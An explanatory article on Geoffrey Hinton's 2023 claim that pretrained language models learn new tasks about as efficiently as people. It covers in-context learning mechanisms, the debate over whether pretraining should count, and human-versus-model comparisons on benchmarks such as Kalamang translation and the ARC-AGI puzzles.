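# Hinton's claim that pretrained language models learn new tasks as fast as humans

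## What did Hinton claim, and where did he say it?

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the founders of modern neural networks, argued that people do not learn new things much faster than machines do. Most researchers had believed that a person can learn a new idea from a few examples, while a neural network needs thousands. Hinton answered that the right comparison was with a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, that has already trained on a vast amount of text. He said such a model can learn a new task from a handful of examples about as quickly as a person can.

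Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and would share the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He made the claim the week he left Google and began warning publicly that AI might escape human control, so many people first heard it as part of that warning.

### The terms

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number called a weight, and the weights, which start out random, store what the network learns. In an example Hinton used that May (transcribed in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*), an untrained network is given a photograph of a bird and outputs a 0.5 probability that it shows a bird, which is no better than a guess. The backpropagation algorithm sends the gap between 0.5 and the right answer, 1, backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change. The weights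 shift slightly, the output rises to 0.501, and the process repeats. One could instead test changes to one weight at a time, but with a billion weights that would take "like, forever", as Hinton said in a later interview on the StarTalk podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026).

Pretraining is the long first phase of this process for a language model. The model predicts each next word in documents that people wrote, and backpropagation corrects its weights.

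There are two common ways to teach a pretrained model something new. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. A practical drawback, according to May (2024) in *Parameter Efficiency, Few-Shot, Zero-Shot, Prompting*, is that every fine-tuned task produces another model as large as the original. In in-context learning, the user puts examples into the model's input and the model continues the pattern, with no change to the weights. *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* (2023) gives an example in which the user types the French word "notre" with its English meaning, "our", and then "oui" followed by a blank. This is called one-shot learning because the input includes one worked example, and it is called zero-shot when there are none.

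Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of examples. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes it as generalising from "past lived experience", and contrasts it with the usual practice in deep learning of starting from "an empty slate". Sample efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given number of examples. Hinton calls it statistical efficiency, and "fast" in his claim refers to this. A model that needed ten thousand examples would be a slow learner in this sense, even if it processed them all in a second.

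### The interview, the talk and the panel

Will Douglas Heaven, senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, interviewed Hinton at home, and the magazine published the interview on 2 May 2023. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) repeated a line from the interview, "I have suddenly switched my views", which was about whether machines will become more intelligent than people. Writers usually trace the claim about learning to the same interview. It is unclear how much of the strong version of that claim, in which the human advantage disappears altogether, is Hinton's own wording and how much is Heaven's summary.

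Hinton and Heaven spoke again on 3 May at EmTech Digital, MIT Technology Review's conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which Heaven attended in person and Hinton joined by video link. According to MIT Sloan, the talk took place two days after the New York Times article in which Hinton first aired his worries. The magazine later released the talk as a podcast episode.

Hinton compares machine learning with human learning in this talk, but in his exchange with Heaven, before the audience's questions, he never compares a person and a model on the same new task. He said that backpropagation may be "a much much better learning algorithm than what we've got". When Heaven asked what he meant by better, he replied that "it can pack more information into only a few connections". He added that digital computers "can learn more things more quickly", since many copies of one model can study different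 data and share what they learn. Neither advantage is about learning from few examples. A network could hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, in a hundredth of the connections, and still need a million examples for every new skill.

He did so five months later, on 7 October 2023, in a panel at the tenth anniversary of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT. CBMM (2023) published the recording, and there is an official transcript. The chair, Tomaso Poggio, had asked what neuroscience and AI could still teach each other. Hinton said that for fifty years he had expected AI to work better the more it resembled the brain, but that he no longer really believed it. He said earlier comparisons had given the same small amount of data to an MIT undergraduate and to a "tabula rasa neural net", his term for an untrained network. If the undergraduate is instead compared with a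 large language model on a new task, he said, "there's not nearly so much difference in statistical efficiency". He identified this as few-shot learning. He said people learn efficiently because they have a rich prior (what a learner already takes to be likely before seeing the new examples), and he saw no reason why a machine could not have one too.

That is a weaker claim than "as fast as humans". "Not nearly so much difference" still allows for a difference, presumably in the undergraduate's favour. Hinton made the comparison in the last minute of a five-minute opening statement, without naming a task, citing an experiment or giving a figure. But an MIT undergraduate is a demanding comparison, and a model that came close to one would be even closer to most people.

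### The argument and its three readings

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The evidence that people learn from fewer examples came from comparing educated people with untrained networks.
2. An educated person brings years of earlier learning to a new task and an untrained network brings none, so the comparison confuses what a learner already knows with how well it learns.
3. A fairer test gives the same new task to a person and to a pretrained model.
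4. In that test the model needs about as few examples as the person, or at any rate not many more.
5. So the old evidence does not show that brains learn more efficiently than artificial networks.

The first three steps require no knowledge of language models, though the first is partly a claim about history. The conclusion is also modest, since it removes a reason for believing that humans are superior but does not establish that humans and models are equal. Hinton similarly said on the panel that the new models had "undermined the kind of argument" that favours the brain. The claim that needs evidence is that the model keeps up with humans in the fairer test, and its wording matters a good deal.

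Suppose a person needs *h* examples to reach some level of accuracy on a new task, a pretrained model needs *m*, and an untrained network needs *u*. The old belief is that *u*/*h* is very large. Hinton's claim could then mean any of these:

- Equal speed on every new task: *m* is about equal to *h*, whatever the task.
- Equal speed on some tasks: *m* is about equal to *h* for certain tasks, and may be far larger for others.
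- A much smaller gap: *m* may well be larger than *h*, but *m*/*h* is far below *u*/*h*.

Suppose a person needs 5 examples to learn a task, an untrained network needs 5,000 and a pretrained model needs 50. Pretraining would then have cut the human lead from a thousandfold to tenfold. Hinton's sentence from October would be true, but it would be false to say that the pretrained model learns "as fast as humans".

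Equal speed on every new task is the boldest of these readings and the easiest to refute, since a single task on which people need clearly fewer examples would disprove it. Equal speed on some tasks is hard to deny, but the claim is not very informative unless we know which tasks and whether anyone chose them before seeing the results. Hinton's October wording commits him only to the claim that the gap is much smaller. The May version, as people usually repeat it, is a claim of equal speed that doesn't specify the range of tasks.

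The smaller gap would still support most of Hinton's argument. If pretraining alone shrinks people's lead from a thousandfold to tenfold, then most of the original lead came from what people already knew. The remaining factor of ten is harder to interpret. It could mean that the brain has a better way of learning, or just that a person's earlier experience suited the task better than the model's did.

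### The belief he was attacking

Cognitive scientists had stated the opposing view clearly. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum began a 2015 article in *Science*, "Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction", with the observation that people can often generalise from a single example, while machine learning methods typically need tens or hundreds. Their test material was handwritten characters from alphabets unfamiliar to the participants. (Salakhutdinov had been Hinton's doctoral student, and one of his best, as Hinton told Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, a podcast.)

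Two years later Lake and Tenenbaum, now with Tomer Ullman and Samuel Gershman, made the case at length in "Building machines that learn and think like people". One of their examples was a DeepMind network that had learned to play Atari video games. It trained for about 924 hours of playing time on each game, while the professional player whose scores served as the human standard had practised for about two hours.

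The Atari network fits Hinton's description exactly, because it started from random weights while the professional player already had prior knowledge. The 2015 study fits less well, because its neural networks had already trained on characters from thirty other alphabets, though that was tiny preparation compared with an adult's. These cognitive scientists attributed the human lead largely to what people already understand, such as how objects move and what other people want, and argued that machines would need something comparable. So Hinton and his opponents agree that prior knowledge makes people learn fast, but they disagree about whether a network can get enough of it by predicting text.

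Hinton had shared the old belief, at least in part. In November 2020, some months after OpenAI had presented GPT-3 as a few-shot learner, he told MIT Technology Review that neural nets were surprisingly good with rather small amounts of data, "but people are even better" (*AI pioneer Geoff Hinton*, 2020). His 2023 statement was therefore a fairly recent change of mind.

Others were revising their expectations at about the same time. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) reported that a language model they were fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions appeared to memorise questions after seeing them once. They first suspected a bug, and wrote that the result contradicts "most prior wisdom about neural network sample efficiency". This is weak support for Hinton's claim, because memorising a question is much less than learning a task. But their reaction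 does show how firmly people who worked with these networks every day had expected them to need repetition.

### What he has said since

Some of Hinton's later remarks sound like a retreat. In the StarTalk interview from February 2026, a host asked him whether AIs are better at learning than we are. He answered "They're solving a slightly different problem from us" rather than saying yes. He estimated that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and lives for about 2 billion seconds, while a large language model has about a trillion connections and gets thousands of times more experience than a person. People have "huge numbers of connections, not much experience", he said, and so need to extract as much as they can from each experience.

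His figures work out to 50,000 connections for every second of a human life. For a model, the ratio is closer to one connection per training example, if we use the trillion examples he mentioned to Mitchell. The comparison is crude because seconds and training examples are different units, but the difference between the ratios is too large for that to matter much.

Taken literally, these remarks don't contradict what Hinton said in 2023. On StarTalk he was talking about everything a person takes in over a lifetime, or a model takes in during pretraining. His 2023 claim covers only what a learner takes in after being given a new task. A model might need thousands of times as much experience as a person to become well educated, and then learn a small new task as fast as the person does.

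The two statements are in tension, though. If the brain gets more out of each experience, one would expect that to help an adult learn a new task too, and not only a child learning the first ten thousand. In-context learning could reconcile them. The model's weights stay fixed while it takes in the new examples, so backpropagation plays no part at that stage, and any weakness it has with small amounts of data need not carry over. This explanation doesn't work for fine-tuning, which uses backpropagation to learn the new task. On the panel Hinton said only "few-shot learning", which could mean either.

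Hinton has also predicted how language models might improve once fresh text runs short. Fortune (2026) quoted him in June 2026 as saying that they "can get hugely smarter without a lot more data". He was describing a model that reasons from its own beliefs to a conclusion, finds that the conclusion conflicts with something else it believes, and learns from the conflict. The remark is easy to misread, but it does not concern how many examples a person needs.

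In the interview with Mitchell, recorded after the Nobel Prize, Hinton recalled what had alarmed him at the beginning of 2023. He said he had come to see AI as "a better form of intelligence than us" because copies of a model can share what they learn. He did not mention the undergraduate and the new task.

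## How can a model learn from a few examples, and should pretraining count?

Hinton's comparison needs a model that can take up a new task while its weights stay exactly as pretraining left them. A made-up task shows how that could work. Suppose someone types these four lines into a pretrained model:

- salmon → tav
- sparrow → tav
- hammer → pol
- saw →

"Tav" and "pol" are nonsense words. The prompt labels animals "tav" and tools "pol" without stating the rule. A good model completes the last line with "pol".

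### What happens inside the model

The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "hammer" can influence the list for the arrow after "saw". The rest of the layer transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the last arrow into a probability for every token that could come next.

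Only these lists of numbers, called activations, change from one prompt to the next, because the model computes them from its input each time. Anything it has learned about "tav" and "pol" exists only in these activations and disappears when the prompt is removed.

Three examples don't settle the rule, either. They fit "words beginning with s get tav" just as well, and that rule gives "tav" for "saw". Most people would probably still write "pol", because sorting by meaning seems more likely than sorting by first letter. That expectation is a prior that came from somewhere other than the three examples.

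This way of using a language model became widely known in May 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named it in-context learning and tested it on more than two dozen datasets. In one test, the model had to recover a word with a random punctuation mark or space between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 got 8% right from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Current models are much stronger, but GPT-3's whole improvement came from examples in the input. On words spelled backwards, it stayed below 1% even with a hundred examples. Its tokens are mostly larger than single letters, which makes any spelling puzzle harder.

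### Working out which task it is

Documents in the pretraining text are coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, and a model predicts the next word better if it has inferred what sort of document the text comes from. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that in-context learning is the same skill applied to a prompt. Its example prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". No biography is written that way, but the lines share a pattern, and GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability.

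In their theory, the model weighs each pattern it met in pretraining (they call it a concept) by how well it fits the prompt, and mixes the predictions accordingly:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts.

This is Bayesian inference. Each example makes the wrong concepts less probable, as long as it adds more information about the right one than the unnatural jumps between examples take away. Xie and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the pretraining data included the right concept.

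They also tested a case that violates that assumption. They generated an artificial language from five concepts and pretrained small transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, on about 10 million tokens of it. They then gave the models prompts of up to 64 examples. Accuracy on the five pretraining concepts rose with more examples, but in-context learning failed on five concepts that were absent from pretraining. This was a toy experiment, and a large model's pretraining covers so much that few tasks are entirely new to it. The result still counts against reading Hinton as promising equal speed on every new task.

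### A learning algorithm inside the network

If Xie and colleagues' explanation is complete, in-context learning is closer to recognising a task than to learning one. But two papers from late 2022 showed that a network with fixed weights can do more than choose among tasks it already knows.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained transformers on linear regression, a standard problem in statistics. Each problem had eight hidden numbers, and the output was the sum of the eight input numbers, each multiplied by its matching hidden number. The researchers drew new hidden numbers for every problem, so the network could not succeed by memorising old answers. The trained network read a series of solved pairs and predicted the output for a new input, and its predictions closely matched those of least squares, the textbook method. In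 a smaller version of the problem, the researchers could recover an estimate of the hidden numbers from the network's activations. In MIT News' *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, Akyürek said of such models, "They don't just memorize these tasks".

How can fixed weights learn anything? Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a neat answer. Gradient descent is the procedure of repeated small corrections by which networks normally train. Take the simplest possible rule, *y* = *w* × *x*, and start with *w* at zero. After one step of gradient descent on *N* solved examples, the prediction for a new input is

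prediction = (η/*N*) × Σ *y*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ × *x*_new,

where η is the size of the step. In words, multiply each earlier input by the new input, use the result to weight the earlier answer, and add everything up. A simplified attention head can do exactly this sum. Suppose the examples are 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, the new input is 5, and η/*N* is 1/14. The sum is 10 + 40 + 90 = 140, and the prediction is 10, which is correct if the rule is doubling. The head has carried out a step of learning merely by processing the prompt.

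Von Oswald and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist and found that small networks learned matching ones in training, including a good step size. But both teams trained their networks on regression problems rather than ordinary text, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of what happens in larger models.

The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Bayesian account describes which answer the model reaches and the gradient-descent account describes a way of computing it. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) cites a body of work in which gradient descent approximates the best Bayesian prediction. In the experiments by Akyürek and colleagues, large networks behaved like Bayesian learners, while single-layer networks came closest to one step of gradient descent.

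### What later work corrects

Many researchers had credited few-shot learning to "induction heads", attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. For the saw, simple copying could produce both "tav" and "pol", since each had followed an arrow, but it would not be able to choose between them.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose activations hold a compact code for the task. Adding that code to a run with no examples can make the model do the task. The researchers disabled each kind of head in turn in 12 language models and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. Accuracy fell substantially when they disabled function vector heads. Disabling induction heads had about as little effect as disabling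 random heads, at least in models with more than a billion weights and when the researchers spared heads that did both jobs. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same order of importance in three more models, but the order is not universal. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads reduced two small models to chance accuracy at predicting artificial token sequences.

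A code for the task is roughly what one would expect if the model is inferring which task it faces. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this Bayesian account to large language models. But these models are not perfect Bayesians. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate a condition that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the examples carries no information. Even in the toy language of Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.

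*Learning without training* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether examples in a prompt teach a model anything or only steer it towards something it could already do. Brown and colleagues had raised this question about GPT-3, and suspected that the answer varied from task to task. They added that it isn't clear what people learn from scratch either. That seems right, and it somewhat weakens the dispute as an objection to Hinton, because an undergraduate who sorts the saw with the hammer is also relying on categories learned long ago.

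### What a prior is worth in examples

Hinton credited his point about rich priors to Bayes, and some arithmetic shows how much a prior can do. Suppose that each example rules out half of the wrong rules, measured by their probability. If the right rule has prior probability *p*, then after *n* examples its probability is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2ⁿ).

If there are 1,024 possible rules, an unprepared learner treats them all as equally likely. In a prepared learner, pretraining has already raised one rule's probability to 1/4 and left the other 1,023 equally likely.

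| Examples seen | Unprepared learner | Prepared, and the favoured rule is right | Prepared, but another rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 3% | 91% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.7% | 43% |
| 14 | 94% | 99.98% | 92% |

The unprepared learner needs 14 examples to become more than 90% confident in the right rule, and the prepared one needs 5. Both use the examples in the same way, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. If the right rule is one that preparation didn't make more likely, the prepared learner also needs 14. A rule with a prior of one in a million would take 24 examples, and the learner could never learn a rule with a prior of zero.

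Pretraining can produce a much larger drop than the one from 14 to 5 when there are more than 1,024 possible rules. Suppose every input consists of twelve yes-or-no features, and the learner considers every way of sorting the inputs into two groups equally likely. There are 4,096 inputs and therefore 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ ways of sorting them. Each example halves the number that remain, so the learner has to see practically every input. A prior that favoured a few simple rules could cut thousands of examples to a handful. Real untrained networks don't treat all rules as equally likely, since their design already favours some over others. Still, a prior alone could produce a gap as large as the one people used to cite in the brain's favour.

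### Who paid for the prior?

The obvious objection is that the model's prior took an enormous amount of training to acquire. In the CBMM recording, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was on the same panel, compares the internet to the coal and oil that happened to be in the ground for the Industrial Revolution.

Surya Ganguli, a neuroscientist at Stanford, quantified the objection in *Can AI Match the Human Brain?* (2024). He said that language models train on about a trillion words, 10,000 times the roughly 100 million a person gets, and estimated that a person would need 24,000 years to read the rest. He also anticipated the reply that 500 million years of evolution had prepared humans to learn. He said that a person inherits all of that preparation through DNA, and the genome holds only about 700 megabytes, equivalent to 600 million words. Adding this to the words a person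 hears gives 700 million, and the model still gets over 1,400 times as many.

The genome figure is less decisive than it sounds, because it measures what evolution passed on, while the trillion words measure what the model took in. It is fairer to compare the genome with the model's finished weights. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is 500 times the size of the genome, so people still start with far less information. The bigger problem is that the genome's size limits how many facts evolution could have passed on, but puts little limit on how good a learner it could have built, because a short file can contain an excellent method of learning.

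One might also object that people take in far more than words, since years of sight, sound and touch add up to a huge number of bits. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the writer Gwern, rejects this objection, arguing that most sensory input is repetitive and that blind or deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence despite receiving much less of it. This is a good answer to anyone who counts raw bits, but it doesn't show that the useful part of the input is small.

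A better reply to Ganguli is that a model learns more from the trillion words than a person learns in childhood. They cover law, chemistry and dozens of languages, and no one knows how many words a model would need to learn only what a twenty-year-old knows.

Hinton can accept Ganguli's figures because his own comparison begins after the preparation is over. If two people each take a month to learn basic Portuguese, they are equally fast at Portuguese, even if one has already studied twenty languages and the other only two. But most of us would suspect that the one who had studied only two is the more gifted learner.

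Whether pretraining should count depends on the question. It shouldn't count when estimating how many examples a model will need to learn an office's filing rules, since the pretraining is finished and nobody has to repeat it for the new task. But a comparison of how much a brain and an artificial network learn from the same experience has to include it, because leaving it out would assume the answer. In his panel remark, Hinton slides from new tasks to the efficiency of brains in general. His remark rebuts the old evidence for the brain's advantage, but not Ganguli's word counts, which are separate evidence for it. Brown and colleagues had already separated the two questions in 2020, writing that GPT-3 had moved closer to human efficiency at test time but still saw far more text in pretraining than a person does in a lifetime.

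### Sutskever's argument from mathematics

Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's and a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks people have more than a good prior. He made the case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said evolution could well have supplied a prior for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. That prior might help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever took this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

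A defender of Hinton could reply that a prior can come from earlier learning as well as from evolution. Someone who starts programming at eighteen has spent years following instructions, giving them, counting things and finding out why something didn't work. This explains how the eighteen-year-old can learn programming quickly, but not how children learn from so little data in the first place. Sutskever had pointed out earlier in the interview that a fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's data, and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply somehow".

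Another reply is that mathematics and programming languages are not arbitrary tests, because people invented them and kept the notations that others could learn. Both may draw on much older abilities, such as judging quantities or keeping track of objects, in which case evolution has helped people learn them. It is also unclear what "quickly" means here, since Sutskever gave no figures for how many examples people need in either subject. Schoolchildren spend a decade on mathematics, and many never get comfortable with algebra.

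If people do have a better learning method, nobody has managed to copy it. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that researchers have proposed many biologically plausible learning rules since 1949, and that all of them do worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. Sutskever also raised the possibility that neurons do more computing than we think, in which case the brain's advantage might lie partly in doing more work on each example. He said he had views about the missing principle but could not discuss them freely.

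## Do models match people when both face the same new task?

To find out whether a person or a model learns faster, researchers must give both the same new task and watch them learn it.

### What a fair test needs

To compare how fast a model and a person learn, the task has to be new to both. Both should get the same examples or the same number of tries, and the experimenter should score them after every step, because a final score alone doesn't separate how fast a learner improved from how good it was at the start. Suppose a model scores 80% in its first round of a game and 85% in its tenth, while a person goes from 20% to 84%. The model finishes ahead, but the person improved far more. Comparing only the rate of improvement can also mislead, since a learner that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points.

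*Reason to Play* (2026) compares people with reasoning models on twelve video games. It counts the steps to a player's first win on a level separately from the steps to each later win. The first count includes the steps spent working out the rules, while the later counts mostly measure how well the player carries out a plan.

The hardest condition to meet is that the task be new to the model. A model's training data is so broad that it may already include the task, in which case the examples in the prompt only trigger what the model learned in training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a likely case. The foundation publishes puzzles made of coloured grids, with each colour represented by a number. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt neither explained the code nor mentioned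 the puzzles. The foundation concluded that the model's training data had included many of them.

Keeping the test questions secret helps only partly, because a company can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions until the secret questions are mostly familiar to it. People also bring relevant experience, since most adults have played some kind of video game. To limit both problems, experimenters invent languages, hide the rules, or choose rules that contradict common sense.

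Untrained networks still need far more practice than people. In *PlayTrain* (2026), they eventually matched people's average score from 100 seconds of play on six of eight simple games. This took a million steps of play on a version of Flappy Bird and 81 million on CoinRun. Human games ended after at most 2,000 steps, so if 100 seconds is about 2,000 steps, the networks needed roughly 500 times as much play as a person on Flappy Bird and 40,000 times as much on CoinRun.

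### Early results in Hinton's favour

A few months before Hinton's interview, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) reported that AdA, a pretrained network but not a language model, adapted about as quickly as people. AdA trained by trial and error in a simulated 3D world, on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. In these tasks, objects react with one another under rules that the player often cannot see. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and something else appear.

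After training, the team froze AdA's weights and gave it 30 hand-made tasks from outside the training set. AdA could remember earlier trials of the same task, which lasted between 10 and 40 seconds each. Human players attempted the same tasks. Both scored higher with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially over the first few trials. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also compared each side's scores with its own best result.

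AdA failed a few tasks that people could solve. One required using one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in AdA's training world. AdA adapts at human speed to tasks that resemble its pretraining, and the equivalent range of tasks would be much wider for a language model.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported a similar match in *Nature* in October 2023. They taught 25 people a made-up instruction language from 14 examples. For example, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant doing the previous thing three times, so "dax fep" called for three red circles. People answered new combinations correctly about 81% of the time, and a small network did about as well. Like AdA, the network had practised on tasks of the same kind as the test, in this case many other made-up languages.

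Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) tested language models and a person on translating Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave several models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. One person, Tanzer himself, learned from the same material. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation, the best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang, while Tanzer scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the book.

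Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the grammar book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the model's improvement came from the examples. Many people had taken the Kalamang result to mean that the model learned the language by reading its grammar. The finding barely weakens Hinton's claim, which was about learning from examples, but it does suggest that the model and the person learned in different ways. The Kalamang tests also measured only final skill, and the only person tested was a motivated linguistics enthusiast.

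### Learning curves for words and rules

More recent studies have given models tasks from psychology experiments. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) tested two models on artificial-language tasks. Both models closely followed the human learning curves in a task about which sequences a simple grammar allows. In a word-formation task with five regular forms and four exceptions, only OpenAI's o3-mini behaved like people. Both models diverged from people when the right form depended on context. People gradually built up more complex patterns, whereas the models seemed to rely on brittle shortcuts.

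*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) uses a task that is almost entirely new. A nonsense adjective stands for a hidden rule, such as "same shape as a yellow object", and the learner has to decide which objects in a set the adjective describes. As in the "tav" and "pol" example, the words are new, but the model, like people, already knows about shapes and colours.

These studies mainly test whether the same things are hard for models and people, rather than how fast each learns. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), for example, a classic set of categories had the same order of difficulty for people and for a network trained on category-learning problems that a language model had written. Two learners could share that order even if one needed ten times as many examples.

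### Games that people learned faster

*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) compared how eight university students and the best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude, improved over 20 rounds of Twenty Questions. All eight students earned more total reward than Claude, and some came close to the reward for perfect questioning. Total reward depends on how well a player starts as well as how much they improve, so it is a rough measure of learning, and eight students is a small group.

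*Language and Experience* (2025) found a much larger gap on ten unfamiliar video games. With ten lives per game, the median participant solved nine of the ten games. Agents that relied on a language model alone never solved more than one level of any game, and often solved none. People's results also varied considerably. In a game that called for systematic experiments with combinations of objects, 40% of them could not solve even two levels.

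Both studies used models that are now well over a year old, and the ARC-AGI results show how quickly such findings have dated.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. His definition compares how much skill a system gains at new tasks with how much prior knowledge and experience it uses. A program that has played a billion games of chess may beat every human and still not be very intelligent, because it needed so much experience to acquire the skill.

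His ARC-AGI-1 puzzles apply the idea to coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. To keep prior knowledge equal, the puzzles rely only on what Chollet considers basic human understanding, such as that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format with harder rules.

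The average person gets a fair number of these puzzles wrong. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 online workers who averaged 76% on one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 64% on another. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* puts the human average on ARC-AGI-2 at 60%. o3's score dates from April 2025, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. The strongest models now infer more of these rules from a few examples than the average person does, although ARC Prize suspects that AI companies trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles.

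Hinton's 2023 claim was about pretrained models, but the ARC Prize Foundation reports that as of March 2026, models without a reasoning stage still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. Progress came from models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train those models a good deal more after pretraining. So the ARC results support a claim about today's reasoning models more than they support Hinton's claim.

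### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring speed of learning. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player gets no instructions and no stated goal. The only way to discover the rules is to act and see what changes. The score for each level compares the number of actions a model took, *a*, with the human figure, *h*:

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

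If people need 10 actions to finish a level and a model needs 100, the model scores 1% for that level. The bonus for needing fewer actions than people is capped. The score counts only actions that affect the game, so thinking doesn't lower it.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on candidate games in San Francisco, allowing each person one attempt per game. It reported that humans could solve 100% of the games, while the best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The contrast is less stark than these figures suggest, because a game counted as solvable if at least two of about ten people had finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

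The forum commenter momom2 objected that the scoring guaranteed high human results and penalized anything below them. The arithmetic partly supports this. Testers stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions, so every level it completed earned at least 4%. A model with a total score of 0.5% could therefore have completed up to an eighth of the levels, but very slowly (later levels count for more).

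In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. By September, Astra had scored 99.9% on the same games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a separate run at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It used about 52% fewer per level on average, which would mean about 19 actions where a typical successful player needed 40.

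The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. This flaw made models look worse in March, but it makes Astra's result more impressive. A better reason for caution is that participants earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving actions. Pressing a key to see what happens takes little effort, and perhaps many of them could have used fewer presses if they had stopped to think.

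The result also depends on how the model's memory works. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard setup, which kept only the notes it wrote, its best score was 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with GPT-5.6, which solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. The setup with memory seems the fairer comparison, since people don't lose their train of thought after every move. The difference remains large with newer models. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the fuller memory and 70.3% without it, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard setup with 81.2%.

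Most models are far from this. On ARC Prize's results page, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on the original puzzles but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 10.05%. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail a game or, once they grasp how it works, to play it about as efficiently as people. It had expected models to solve games slowly before they solved them efficiently.

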